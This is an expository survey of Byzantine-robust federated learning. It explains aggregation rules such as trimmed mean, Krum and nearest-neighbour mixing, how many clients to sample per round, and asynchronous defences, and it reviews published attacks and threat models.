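# Byzantine-robust federated learning across many devices, organisations, server tiers and peer-to-peer networks

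## Federated learning with a trusted server, and what robust aggregation assumes

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate devices or organisations hold, without gathering the data in one place. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the model's parameters. The server combines these changes into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the name and the basic method at Google, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because the photos people take and the messages they type are good training data but are private and expensive to upload. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library for testing defences and adds the examples of hospitals and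 financial institutions, which law and ethics often bar from sharing records.

Because the data stay with the clients, the server cannot directly check that an update (the vector of parameter changes a client sends) came from honest training. Researchers call a client Byzantine, a term from distributed computing, if it may send anything, whether through malice, faulty hardware or corrupted data. Byzantine clients may also collude. Byzantine-robust aggregation means combining the updates so that a minority of Byzantine clients can do only limited damage. Researchers designed most of the methods for a simple setting in which one trusted server receives an update from every client in every round.

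### One round of federated averaging

The algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, federated averaging, repeats the same few steps:

1. The server picks a random subset of the clients and sends each of them the current model.
2. Each chosen client improves the model on its own data. It splits the data into small batches, computes for each batch the gradient (the direction in parameter space in which the error rises fastest), and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction. It may pass over its data several times.
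3. Each client sends back the difference between the model it ended with and the model it received.
4. The server averages these updates, giving more weight to clients with more training examples, and adds the average to the shared model.

Step 2 saves communication, which is scarce on phones. By having clients do more work between messages, McMahan and colleagues cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with sending one gradient at a time. They listed clients that send corrupted updates among the practical problems they did not address.

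### What one client can do to an average

Suppose the model has a single parameter and five clients report the updates 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −96. The mean is −18.4, so one client has reversed the direction of the combined update and made it much larger. The median, the middle value when the five are in order, is 1.0.

The attacker could have chosen any other result just as easily. To make the mean of the five updates equal −18.4, it multiplies −18.4 by five and subtracts the sum of the other four updates, 4.0, which gives −96. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves the general version: if the server uses any fixed weighted sum in which every client has a non-zero weight, a single Byzantine client can make the output equal any vector. The attacker needs to know the other updates to hit an exact target, but it can wreck the model without that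 knowledge by sending a very large number.

### The aggregation rules

A robust aggregation rule replaces the average in step 4. The simplest rules work on each parameter separately. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed two of them in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the clients' values for each parameter. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values, with the same fixed share removed at each end, and averages the rest. In the example, dropping one value at each end leaves 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, whose mean is 0.97.

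Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, picks one client's whole update and discards the others. It scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its n − b − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of clients and b is the largest number that may be Byzantine, and picks the update with the lowest score. In the example it picks 1.0. Krum leaves out the more distant updates because two colluding clients could defeat a rule that picked the update closest to all the rest. One would send a remote vector that drags the centre of the group away, and the other would send the new centre. A common variant, MultiKrum, averages several of the best-scoring updates.

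The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Minimising the total squared distance would give the mean instead. For single numbers, the geometric median is the ordinary median. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019) built a federated method on it in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, and point out that it withstands corruption of up to half the total weight without needing to be told how many clients are corrupt.

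With norm clipping, the server shrinks any update whose length exceeds a threshold down to that threshold, then averages as usual. An attacker can still shift the mean, but only by a bounded amount. With a threshold of 2, the −96 becomes −2 and the mean becomes 0.4. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested this defence in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* against attackers who scale up their updates to overpower everyone else's.

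Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) proposed nearest-neighbour mixing (NNM) in *Fixing by Mixing* as a step to run before one of the other rules. NNM replaces every update with the average of its n − b nearest updates, including itself, so that honest updates move closer together. In the example, all four honest values become 1.0 and the attacker's becomes about −23.3, which a median then removes.

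### Measuring robustness

To compare such rules, researchers need a common measure of how far an attacker can push the result. The standard one also comes from *Fixing by Mixing*. An aggregation rule A is (n, b, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors w₁, …, wₙ and any group S containing n − b of them,

‖A(w₁, …, wₙ) − w̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) · Σ_{i∈S} ‖wᵢ − w̄_S‖².

Here w̄_S is the average of the vectors in S, |S| is their number, and the double bars denote length. The left side is the squared distance between the rule's output and the average of S. The sum on the right, divided by |S|, is the variance of S, which measures how widely its vectors scatter around their average. The robustness coefficient κ limits how large the squared distance can be relative to the variance. Because it is unknown which n − b clients are honest, the inequality has to hold for every group of that size.

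In the five-number example, the honest values have mean 1.0 and variance 0.005. The trimmed mean is off by 0.033, so its squared error is about 0.2 times the variance. The plain average's squared error is about 75,000 times the variance, and no finite κ bounds this ratio because the attacker could have sent an even larger value. Clipping before averaging also fails. If all four honest clients had sent exactly 1.0, their variance would be zero and a robust rule would have to return exactly 1.0, but the clipped average would still be 0.4.

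No rule can satisfy the definition once half the clients may be Byzantine. Suppose b = 5 and there are ten clients, five of which send 0 and five of which send 1. If the clients sending 0 are the honest group, the rule must output 0, because they agree perfectly. If the clients sending 1 are the honest group, it must output 1 for the same reason. The server receives the same values in both cases, so no rule can output the required answer in each.

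The same argument also limits robustness when fewer than half the clients are Byzantine. Allouah and colleagues used it to show that κ is at least b/(n − 2b) for every rule. With 100 clients, that minimum is 0.125 when 10 may be Byzantine, 2 when 40 may be, and 24.5 when 49 may be. The breakdown point, the Byzantine fraction at which a method loses its guarantee, is therefore at most one half, and the guarantee is already weak some way below that fraction.

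Most published κ values are upper bounds, and some are loose. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) defined the smallest κ that works for each rule and gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, nine years after its introduction. Practitioners had long preferred MultiKrum based on experiments. For 17 clients, of which 4 may be Byzantine, the paper's formulas give a κ of at most 8.4 for Krum and at most 5.3 for the version of MultiKrum that averages the best 13 updates.

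### Why different data leave a permanent error

The definition ties the attacker's power to the variance of the honest updates. If all honest clients had the same data, their gradients would differ only by sampling noise. In practice, one phone's owner may write in Portuguese and another's in English, so the two phones' gradients point in different directions even when both are honest. The usual measure of this heterogeneity is ζ², an upper bound, at every model, on the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the mean honest gradient.

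Consider a model with one parameter and ten clients, at most two of them Byzantine. According to the clients' reports, the best value is 0 for eight of them and 1 for the other two. If those two are attackers, the right answer is 0. But they may be honest clients with unusual data, with two attackers among the other eight, in which case the right answer is 0.25, the average over the honest clients. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so more training rounds would not help it tell them apart. If it chooses 0.125, it is wrong by 0.125 either way.

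This is the error floor. For the version of training in which every client sends its full gradient each round, Allouah and colleagues proved that after T rounds the squared length of the honest clients' average gradient, which would be zero at a perfect solution, is at most

4κζ² + 4L(F(x₀) − F*)/T.

F(x₀) − F* is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, and L measures how abruptly the gradient can change. The second term vanishes as T grows, but the first does not depend on T, so training longer does not reduce it. They also restate an earlier result that no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of (b/n)ζ², so a better aggregation rule can help only up to that limit.

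In federated averaging, clients take several local steps on random batches. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, found a floor of order (b/n)(σ²/K + ζ²) when every client takes part, where σ² is the noise from random batches and K is the number of local steps. If the step size is suitably small, taking more local steps averages out the noise but does not reduce ζ².

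The trimmed mean reaches the error floor up to a constant factor, as long as the Byzantine share stays clear of one half, but Krum and the two medians do not. For example, if 100 honest clients split evenly between −1 and +1, their average is 0, but a single attacker sending +1 moves the median to 1. That puts the result as far from the honest average as any honest client is, though only one client in 101 is Byzantine. For these rules, the error therefore stays on the order of ζ² however few attackers there are.

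NNM, the proposed repair, turns a rule with coefficient κ into one whose coefficient is at most 8b(κ + 1)/(n − b), which becomes small when b is small. Allouah and colleagues tested it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, which they divided very unevenly among 17 clients, 4 of them Byzantine. They ran five attacks against each rule. The table gives the accuracy under the most damaging attack, next to the κ their formulas guarantee for the rule without NNM. Plain averaging reached 98% when there was no attack.

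| Rule | Guaranteed κ, rule alone | Worst accuracy, rule alone | Worst accuracy, NNM first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 3.9 | 27% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 8.3 | 58% | 75% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 8.3 | 19% | 75% |
| Krum | 8.7 | 10% | 70% |

Krum alone did no better than random guessing among ten digits. NNM greatly improved every rule, but the best combination was still 19 points less accurate than training without an attack. These figures favour the defences because they record the highest accuracy reached at any point in training.

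The theory predicts little of this. The trimmed mean has by far the best guarantee of the four but, on its own, did much worse than the geometric median. With 4 Byzantine clients in 17, the formula for NNM gives a larger κ than each rule has without it. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) states that NNM improves the guarantee only when b/n is below κ/(8 + 9κ), which never exceeds one ninth. Above that share, the evidence for NNM is experimental. A worst-case κ is useful for proving what is impossible and showing how error grows with b, but it is a poor guide to choosing a rule.

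Treating ζ² as a constant is a simplification, since honest gradients may differ more at some stages of training than at others. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026) tracks this change from round to round for regression problems and keeps the same notion of κ.

When clients' data are heterogeneous, a rule that discards outliers will sometimes discard an honest client whose data are merely rare, even if nobody attacks. Allouah and colleagues acknowledged in their 2024 paper that this can filter out minority perspectives.

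### Two kinds of attack

Crude attacks such as the −96 are easy to defend against. Untargeted attacks, which aim to make the model worse at its main task, are more effective when they exploit the spread of honest updates. The Byzantine clients agree on a small shift in a harmful direction and keep it within the range of the honest clients' updates. Yin and colleagues noted that such moderate values are hard to detect and can still significantly reduce performance.

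A backdoor, or targeted attack, trains a model to misbehave only when a particular trigger is present, so people who judge the model by its overall performance can miss it. Sun and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels certain green cars as birds but classifies other cars correctly. A guarantee in terms of κ limits only how far attackers can move the aggregate, so it can still allow a backdoor that needs only a small change.

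### The standard assumptions

The guarantees above hold in a setting that the literature often takes for granted. It amounts to six assumptions:

- Every client reports in every round. Federated averaging itself samples clients, but most work on robustness before 2024 ignored this, and a small sample can by chance contain a larger share of attackers than the population does.
- The Byzantine share is below one half, and the operator knows an upper bound on it. The trimmed mean, Krum and NNM all need such a bound as an input. Krum's original analysis also requires slightly more room, with 2b + 2 < n.
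- One server does all the aggregating.
- That server is honest. Blanchard and colleagues assume a reliable server outright, and McMahan and colleagues concede that clients must place some trust in it.
- The server has access to each update separately, because it has to compare them. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only their sum, takes this away.
- Identities are genuine. The bound b counts client accounts, so an attacker who can register fake clients can raise the Byzantine share without compromising a single real device.

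The standard setting is pessimistic in one respect. Blanchard and colleagues assume that the attackers know the aggregation rule and all the honest updates, and that they coordinate perfectly. Real attackers may have much less information and coordination.

### Four arrangements

Federated systems differ in who the clients are and how they share their updates. In cross-device learning, the clients are thousands to billions of phones or sensors, few of which take part in any one round. Sun and colleagues say a realistic mobile system has ten million devices or more, of which the server selects perhaps 100 to 1,000 per round. In cross-silo learning, the clients are a few to about a hundred organisations, such as hospitals or banks, which know one another and take part in nearly every round.

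A hierarchical system puts edge servers, or hubs, between the clients and the central server. Each hub aggregates the updates of nearby clients and passes on the result. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (Malinovskii, 2026) illustrates the design with 4 hubs and 12 clients.

Decentralised learning has no server. Each participant keeps its own copy of the model, trains it, and repeatedly combines it with the copies its neighbours send, a process known as gossip. A participant may keep the same neighbours throughout or draw new ones at random each round.

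## Sampling a few phones per round: when attackers become the majority

A robust aggregation rule uses only one round's updates at a time, so its guarantee depends on the share of attackers in that round. In cross-device learning, the server samples perhaps a few hundred phones out of millions. If one phone in ten is Byzantine, a typical sample contains about the same share, but over hundreds or thousands of training rounds, chance will occasionally produce a sample with a far larger one.

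Allouah and colleagues (2024) worked out how large the sample must be to make an attacker majority unlikely over a whole training run. Their algorithm, FedRo, keeps the random sampling and local training steps of federated averaging but replaces the average with a robust rule.

### From a minority of phones to a majority of the sample

If the server samples a single client per round, it has nothing to compare the update with, so a Byzantine client has full control of the model whenever the server picks it. Training over T rounds can succeed only if the server picks an honest client every time, which has probability (1 − b/n)^T. With 10% Byzantine clients and 500 rounds, that probability is about 10⁻²³. With 1% Byzantine clients, it is 0.7%, and even if only one client in a thousand is Byzantine, the run fails about 39% of the time.

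Sampling ten clients per round lowers the risk but doesn't eliminate it. If 10% of a large population is Byzantine, the chance that at least five of the ten sampled clients are Byzantine is only 0.16% in any one round, but the chance of this happening at least once in 500 rounds is 56%.

One such round can undo all the training before it. Once attackers make up half the sample, no rule can distinguish the honest half from the other, and a median or trimmed mean may output whatever the attackers agreed to send. An earlier analysis by Data and Diggavi avoided the problem by assuming that attackers make up less than a third of the sample in every round, but Allouah and colleagues point out that random sampling does not ensure this.

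### How large the sample has to be

Their answer is a minimum sample size:

n̂_th = ⌈ln(4T/(1 − p)) / D(1/2, b/n)⌉ + 2.

Here T is the number of rounds, p is the probability with which the operator wants the whole run to avoid a bad round, and the brackets mean rounding up. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far an observed share α lies from the true share β:

D(α, β) = α ln(α/β) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − β)).

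It is zero when the two shares are equal and grows as they move apart. For α = 1/2 it simplifies to ½ ln(1/(4β(1 − β))).

The formula follows from a standard probability bound. When a share β of the population is Byzantine, the chance that a sample of n̂ clients has a Byzantine share of at least α is at most e^(−n̂D(α, β)), for any α above β. The chance that this happens at least once in T rounds is at most T times that bound. If the operator accepts a total risk of 1 − p, the sample must satisfy T·e^(−n̂D) ≤ 1 − p, which means n̂ ≥ ln(T/(1 − p))/D. The formula's additional factor of 4 and the 2 added to it leave room for rounding, because the number of attackers that the rule tolerates, b̂, must be a whole number below half of n̂.

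Allouah and colleagues used T = 500, p = 0.99 and 10% Byzantine clients in one experiment. The logarithm is ln(200,000) = 12.21 and D is 0.511. Dividing the first by the second gives 23.9, and rounding up to 24 and adding 2 gives a minimum of 26 clients. The minimum rises to 57 at 20% Byzantine, where D is 0.223, and to 601 at 40%, where D is 0.020.

The minimum sample size depends on the Byzantine share of the population. The population size, n, matters only as an upper limit, because the server never needs to sample more clients than exist. A sample of 26 protects a billion phones as well as it protects ten thousand, just as an opinion poll of a large country needs no more respondents than a poll of a small one. The number of rounds has little effect because it enters the formula through a logarithm. Going from 500 rounds to a million would raise the minimum from 26 to 41.

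The required sample size depends heavily on the Byzantine share, which the operator has to guess. If the true share is 20%, an operator who planned for 10% and sampled 26 clients has less than half the sample the formula requires.

The formula also gives a larger sample than necessary. Exact binomial probabilities show that, with 10% Byzantine clients in a very large population, a sample of 17 keeps the risk over 500 rounds below 1%. Allouah and colleagues also proved that if too few clients are sampled, the probability of failure exceeds the accepted level. This lower bound shows that the logarithmic dependence on T is unavoidable, but its constants are so weak that, for the same settings, it rules out only samples of one or two clients.

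### When a larger sample stops helping

Meeting the minimum sample size makes an attacker majority unlikely, but does not make the remaining error small. With 26 clients sampled, Allouah and colleagues set b̂ to 11 to allow for an unlucky round. The rule must therefore withstand 42% attackers, although only 10% of the population is Byzantine.

This caution weakens the guarantee in every round, including ordinary ones. For any rule, κ is now at least b̂/(n̂ − 2b̂), which is 2.75 for 11 attackers in 26, compared with 0.125 when every client takes part and 10% are Byzantine. The error that attackers can cause is proportional to κ, so a small sample may be safe from collapse but still give a much weaker guarantee.

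In a larger sample, the share of attackers stays closer to the population's share, so the operator can lower b̂/n̂. With 100 clients, the condition behind the formula allows a b̂ of about 27, and the limit on κ falls to about 0.6. With 369 clients, the limit is below 0.3. The server can easily compute the best b̂ for a given sample size, which is the smallest whole number that keeps the risk acceptable.

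The gains eventually level off. Allouah and colleagues give a second threshold,

n̂_opt = ⌈max{1/(1/2 − b/n)², 3/(b/n)} · ln(4T/(1 − p))⌉ + 2,

above which the error has the best possible order. Earlier work had shown that attackers can always cause an error proportional to b/n. Above n̂_opt, the tolerated share b̂/n̂ is at most a constant multiple of b/n, so that further sampling can improve the constant but nothing else. In ordinary federated averaging, by contrast, a larger sample always reduces the leading error term.

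The following table applies both formulas to 500 rounds and a 99% chance of avoiding a bad round.

| Byzantine share of the population | Minimum sample (n̂_th) | Sample beyond which gains level off (n̂_opt) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 3,664 |
| 10% | 26 | 369 |
| 20% | 57 | 186 |
| 30% | 143 | 308 |
| 40% | 601 | 1,223 |

The last column first falls and then rises because the server needs a large sample at both extremes. When attackers are rare, the ideal error is very small, and the server can safely set b̂/n̂ close to their true share only if the sample is large. When attackers are close to half of the clients, the server needs a large sample to be sure that they remain a minority. An operator facing a low Byzantine share therefore doesn't have to sample thousands of clients per round, but sampling fewer gives up some accuracy that is achievable in principle.

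"Best possible order" is also a loose standard. For Byzantine shares below one eighth, the proof shows that b̂/n̂ is at most 7/3 of the true share. For higher shares, it uses only the bound b̂/n̂ < 1/2, which holds for any permitted sample. The formula is useful for showing that the server need not contact everyone, but operators can calculate b̂ directly to see how much another hundred phones would help.

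### Local steps and the noise that hides attackers

Local steps reduce the batch noise in which attackers can hide their false updates. When the server samples clients, the part of FedRo's error bound that never goes away is

165κ(σ²/K + 6ζ²),

where K is the number of local steps, σ² the batch noise and ζ² the heterogeneity. With a rule such as the trimmed mean, κ is of order b̂/n̂ if b̂/n̂ stays clear of one half.

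If σ² is twelve times ζ², the expression in brackets is 18ζ² with one local step and 7ζ² with twelve, and it can never fall below 6ζ².

The result requires the clients' step size to be at most 1/(16LK), where L measures how abruptly the gradient can change and K is the number of local steps, so doubling K halves the largest allowed step size. Larger steps would let the local models drift further apart as each client fits its own data, and attackers could then do more damage. Some drift remains even with small steps, but the error it causes vanishes as the number of rounds grows. In the earlier bound by Data and Diggavi, the error grew in proportion to K, so taking more local steps weakened the guarantee.

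A client could reduce noise by the same amount by computing one gradient on a batch K times as large. The result is useful in practice because federated averaging already takes several local steps, and these steps help against attackers.

Other defences reduce the noise with momentum, which averages a client's gradients over many rounds. Allouah and colleagues left momentum out because a phone in a large population may take part only once or twice, too rarely to build a useful history.

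### What the experiments tested

In their main experiment, Allouah and colleagues looked for the minimum sample size in practice. They trained an image classifier on part of FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, which they split unevenly among 150 clients, 30 of them Byzantine. The server ran 500 rounds with samples of 1 to 56 clients, set b̂ to about half the sample, and aggregated with nearest-neighbour mixing followed by the trimmed mean. Training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients.

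For a 20% Byzantine share, the formula gives a threshold of 57, about twice the observed one. We would expect such a gap from a cautious bound, particularly with only 150 clients. Each Byzantine client the server draws leaves fewer to be drawn, which makes extreme samples rarer than in a huge population.

In this experiment, attackers reversed the sign of their updates when the sample contained no more than b̂ of them. When it contained more, the experimenters set every parameter of the model to zero. A network of this type cannot recover from that state, because the gradients of its hidden layers are then zero as well. The experiment therefore measures how often chance produces a sample with too many attackers. It assumes that those attackers would destroy the model, and does not show whether any particular attack could.

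A separate experiment used the recommended settings with 15 Byzantine clients out of 150. The server sampled 26 clients per round for 500 rounds on FEMNIST. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it sampled 29 per round for 1,500 rounds and set b̂ to 13. The attackers tried four strategies:

- In sign flipping, they reverse the direction of their updates.
- In "fall of empires", they send a vector that points against the honest average.
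- In "a little is enough", they shift the average slightly and stay within the spread of honest updates.
- In mimic, they all copy one honest client, so that its data count for too much.

Allouah and colleagues present these runs as support for the theory. The runs are a reasonable check on the recommended sample sizes, but the CIFAR-10 data were spread uniformly over the clients, which removes most of the heterogeneity that makes robust aggregation difficult.

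They then varied the number of local steps from 5 to 35 under the same four attacks, with a client step size of 1/K. More steps made the model more accurate against the stronger attacks, as the bound predicts. Some of the improvement may simply come from more training, since clients that take seven times as many steps also process seven times as many batches. The FEMNIST runs in this experiment had 30 Byzantine clients but still sampled only 26 clients in total per round. That is too few for the guarantee to hold when 20% of clients are Byzantine, and it is also below the failure point in the first experiment.

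### Limiting the harm of a bad round

FedRo makes Byzantine majorities rare. The alternative is to limit what they can do when they occur. *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues, 2023) proposes such a method, Byz-VR-MARINA-PP. It works even if the server samples one client per round and that client is sometimes Byzantine.

The server keeps a running estimate of the gradient and corrects it each round instead of computing it afresh:

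1. The server moves the model a short way against the estimated gradient.
2. In most rounds, it samples a few clients. Each computes how much its gradient changed between the old model and the new one, using the same batch of data for both, and sends the difference.
3. The server clips each difference to a maximum length, combines the clipped differences with a robust rule, and adds the result to its estimate.
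4. With a small probability q, the server instead samples a much larger group. These clients send full gradients computed on all their data, and the server replaces its estimate with a robust aggregate of them.

This works because of how the clipping length is chosen. If the loss is smooth, a gradient cannot change by more than a constant 𝓛 times the distance the model has moved. Malinovsky and colleagues clip at 2𝓛 times that distance, so the gradient differences that honest clients send, if uncompressed, are always short enough to pass through unchanged. A Byzantine majority can still corrupt the estimate, but only by an amount proportional to the model's last step. The longest false update that can get through therefore shrinks as training settles and the steps become shorter, which does not happen with ordinary norm clipping at a fixed threshold.

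To show why clipping is necessary, Malinovsky and colleagues designed the shift-back attack. Byzantine clients behave honestly while they are a minority in the sample. When they have a majority, they all send the difference between the starting model and the current one, which returns the model to its starting point. In the experiment, the server sampled four clients per round from 15 honest and 5 Byzantine ones, so attackers had a strict majority in only about 3% of rounds. That was enough to keep the model stuck at its starting point without clipping, but with clipping it converged to the exact solution.

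This was an easy problem, however. The model was a logistic regression, and every client had the entire dataset, so honest clients did not differ at all. In a harder test, the researchers trained neural networks on MNIST digits split unevenly among 20 clients, 5 of them malicious. Clipping was again the only thing that stopped shift-back, and it did at least as well as no clipping under the other attacks. For these networks, they replaced steps 2 and 4 with a simpler scheme based on momentum, because the original noise reduction works poorly in deep learning. The convergence proof does not cover that version.

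Allouah and colleagues object to the size of the remaining error in Malinovsky and colleagues' theorem. It is of order ζ²/q, so the guarantee weakens as large rounds become rarer. Large rounds must be rare because they require every participating client to process all its data. To keep the total computation comparable with FedRo's, q must be about 1/m, where m is the number of training examples per client. With 1,000 examples on each phone, the error bound is then on the order of 1,000 times larger.

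The large rounds are also a problem for phone networks because the paper's condition makes the required sample proportional to the population. These rounds are safe only if attackers cannot exceed the rule's tolerance in any possible sample. With 10% Byzantine clients and a rule that tolerates 40%, the large sample must contain a quarter of all clients, which is 250,000 phones at once in a system of a million. FedRo's minimum of 26 does not change with the population, so it is much easier to meet in very large systems.

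Malinovsky replies in his 2026 thesis, which spells his name Malinovskii, that methods such as FedRo have some probability of diverging that grows with every round, whereas clipping keeps the model under control in every round. The thesis also introduces a simpler variant of the clipping method with a smaller remaining error. The risk does grow with the number of rounds if the sample size is fixed, but an operator can offset this by sampling slightly more clients, since going from 500 to a million rounds requires only 15 more per round. Malinovsky's argument is stronger when the server cannot reach a few dozen clients per round, or when the Byzantine share is so close to one half that the minimum sample runs into the thousands.

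Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025) independently tested both approaches in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*. They trained on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, 5 of them Byzantine, and each client joined a round with probability 10%. Rounds had 2.5 participants on average, and attackers outnumbered honest clients in about 7% of them. Federated averaging with a robust rule, which is essentially FedRo with one local step, collapsed within the first pass over the data. The momentum version of the clipping method remained stable in most runs, but it was less accurate than their own method and sometimes failed badly when clients had different data. With no attackers, it was the least accurate of the methods they compared, which they attribute to clipping honest updates.

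The collapse does not contradict the theory of Allouah and colleagues, because two or three clients are far below the minimum it requires. It shows what happens when an operator adds a robust rule to a small sample and assumes that the guarantee for the whole population still applies. Otsuka and colleagues also criticise FedRo for omitting momentum, because without it attackers can hide a small push in the noise of every round and let the pushes add up. They propose that the server keep each absent client's last contribution and include it in the aggregation, which is better suited to clients that return often.

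### When attackers are online more often

All these calculations assume that the server samples clients uniformly from the population, but a real server can sample only from the devices that are available. Honest owners' phones drop out when the battery is low or the connection is poor. An attacker can keep its devices available, so attackers can make up a larger share of the available devices than of the population.

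Suppose 10% of devices are malicious and always online, while each honest device is online a tenth of the time. At any moment, the malicious 10% of the population is online, along with about a tenth of the honest 90%, which is another 9%. Attackers therefore make up about 10/19, or 53%, of the devices the server can choose from.

No sample size helps in this case, and a larger sample makes a Byzantine majority more certain. Clipping does not solve the problem either. It can limit the damage from an occasional Byzantine majority in a small round, but here attackers would usually also have a majority in the large rounds that are supposed to correct the estimate. Malinovsky and colleagues list non-uniform sampling as future work.

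With the same difference in availability, attackers make up half of the available devices when they control one device in eleven. Below that share, the difference mainly increases the sample required. If 5% of devices are malicious, attackers make up 34% of those available, and the minimum sample for 500 rounds rises from 17 clients to 244. An operator who knows how often devices are online can account for this by replacing b/n in the formula with the attackers' share of available devices.

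The server could also limit how often each device takes part. If a device may contribute only once a day, and most honest phones come online daily, constant availability gives an attacker little advantage. This works only if the server can recognise a returning device, and an attacker who can register fake clients could avoid the limit by using a new identity each time. The next section covers estimates of what share of devices a real attacker could control, which vary widely.

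### When updates arrive one at a time

So far the server has waited for all the sampled clients before it updates the model. The slowest phone then sets the pace. In asynchronous training, the server acts on each update as soon as it arrives, sends the new model back to that client, and carries on. If client i computed its gradient g on the model as it was τ updates ago, the server's step is

w^(t+1) = w^t − η·g_i^(t−τ),

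where w is the model and η is the step size. Fast clients no longer wait for slow ones, but many updates are stale, because they answer to a version of the model that the server has since replaced.

When each update changes the model by itself, the server again has a sample of one, and the median of a single vector is that vector. Staleness makes detection harder, because an honest update from an old model may look as odd as a malicious one. Attackers who reply quickly also gain influence, as those who are always online do. If 10% of clients are Byzantine and reply ten times as often as the others, they send 53% of the updates.

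One remedy is for the server to wait for a small batch of updates, which is slower but lets the usual rules work again. BASGD, an earlier method, similarly collects updates in several buffers, averages within each buffer, and takes the median of those averages. In other methods, the server compares each arriving update with a gradient computed on its own trusted dataset. This solves the comparison problem, but in many federated systems the server has no such data.

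*SecureAFL* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage defence that handles each update on arrival and needs no trusted data.

The server first checks whether the client's gradient has changed at a plausible rate. It divides the distance between the client's new and previous gradients by the distance between the two models on which the client computed them. It discards the new gradient if this ratio is abnormally high compared with those it has recorded before. Like the clipping method of Malinovsky and colleagues, the check relies on the fact that, on a smooth loss, a small change in the model should produce only a small change in the gradient. Because the check uses the model version that the client had, an honest client does not fail it merely for being slow.

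Next, the server estimates what every other client would have sent at this point, based on that client's earlier updates and how the model has changed since. Finally, it takes the coordinate-wise median of the one real update and all the estimates, so the median has one input for each client. A client that replies ten times as often still has only one input, so attackers remain a minority of the inputs as long as they are a minority of the clients.

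The first stage alone would miss a malicious client that trains honestly on deliberately mislabelled data, because its gradients change as smoothly as other clients' and the ratio does not stand out. Against such a client, the defence depends on the median and therefore on the quality of the estimates.

Gao and colleagues tested SecureAFL on five datasets, including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of Udacity driving images. They compared it with seven other asynchronous methods under five untargeted attacks, five targeted attacks and an adaptive attack designed with knowledge of the defence. They report that SecureAFL limited the damage from all these attacks, even with a large proportion of malicious clients, and clearly outperformed the existing robust methods. The attackers in these tests could see every client's update, which most real attackers could not.

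SecureAFL requires more than FedRo, however, because the server needs a usable history for every client. For a model with 10 million parameters, one update takes about 40 megabytes at 32-bit precision, so the server would need 40 terabytes to store just the latest update from each of a million clients. A phone joining for the first time has no history, and an estimate based on a single update from weeks ago is unlikely to be accurate. SecureAFL therefore suits a stable group of clients that differ in speed but keep coming back. Collecting a sufficiently large random sample before each update remains the better-supported choice for a large population of phones that each take part once or twice.

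## How much protection a billion-device system needs

The calculations so far have mostly assumed, as most research does, that at least 10% of the phones are Byzantine. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that no attacker could plausibly control so many. They conclude that a large phone network needs only a defence that takes little computation, such as norm clipping, and that even plain averaging holds up well. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which uses federated learning to train word prediction in its Gboard keyboard.

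### The argument from scale

Gboard had about a billion installations. Published attacks assumed that up to 25% of clients were compromised, which for Gboard would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the price of a cheap phone at about $25, so the hardware alone would cost $6.25 billion.

The attacker could instead hijack other people's phones. That would require evading antivirus software and Android's own abuse checks, and paying engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changed. Anyone with that much access could make money more directly through stolen passwords, bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the company that makes the app could more plausibly control a double-digit percentage of devices, but could probably also tamper with the server, and robust aggregation assumes an honest server.

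In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training data on a device, and the genuine app still computes the update. In model poisoning, the attacker takes over the device's software and can send any update. Model poisoning does more damage per device but requires breaking into each one. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore consider it realistic for an attacker to compromise up to 0.1% of devices for data poisoning, but only up to 0.01% for model poisoning. They based these limits on surveys and discussions among experts, so the limits are informed judgements rather than measurements.

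In a system of a billion phones, 0.01% is still 100,000 phones, which cost $2.5 million. The same percentages amount to far fewer phones in a smaller system, yet the paper applies them to any cross-device system with a thousand clients or more. Among 100,000 phones, 0.01% is ten phones, which cost $250. An attacker with $25,000 could buy a thousand phones and control about 1% of the system. The attacker's budget limits how many devices it can control, so the argument is strongest for the largest systems.

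### Is plain averaging "highly robust"?

To test the argument, Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated federated training on three datasets. FEMNIST had 34,000 clients, CIFAR-10 had 1,000, and Purchase (shopping records in 100 classes) had 5,000. The server sampled 50 clients per round for FEMNIST and 25 for the others, over 500 to 1,000 rounds. The paper's introduction gives these accuracies for plain averaging:

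| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

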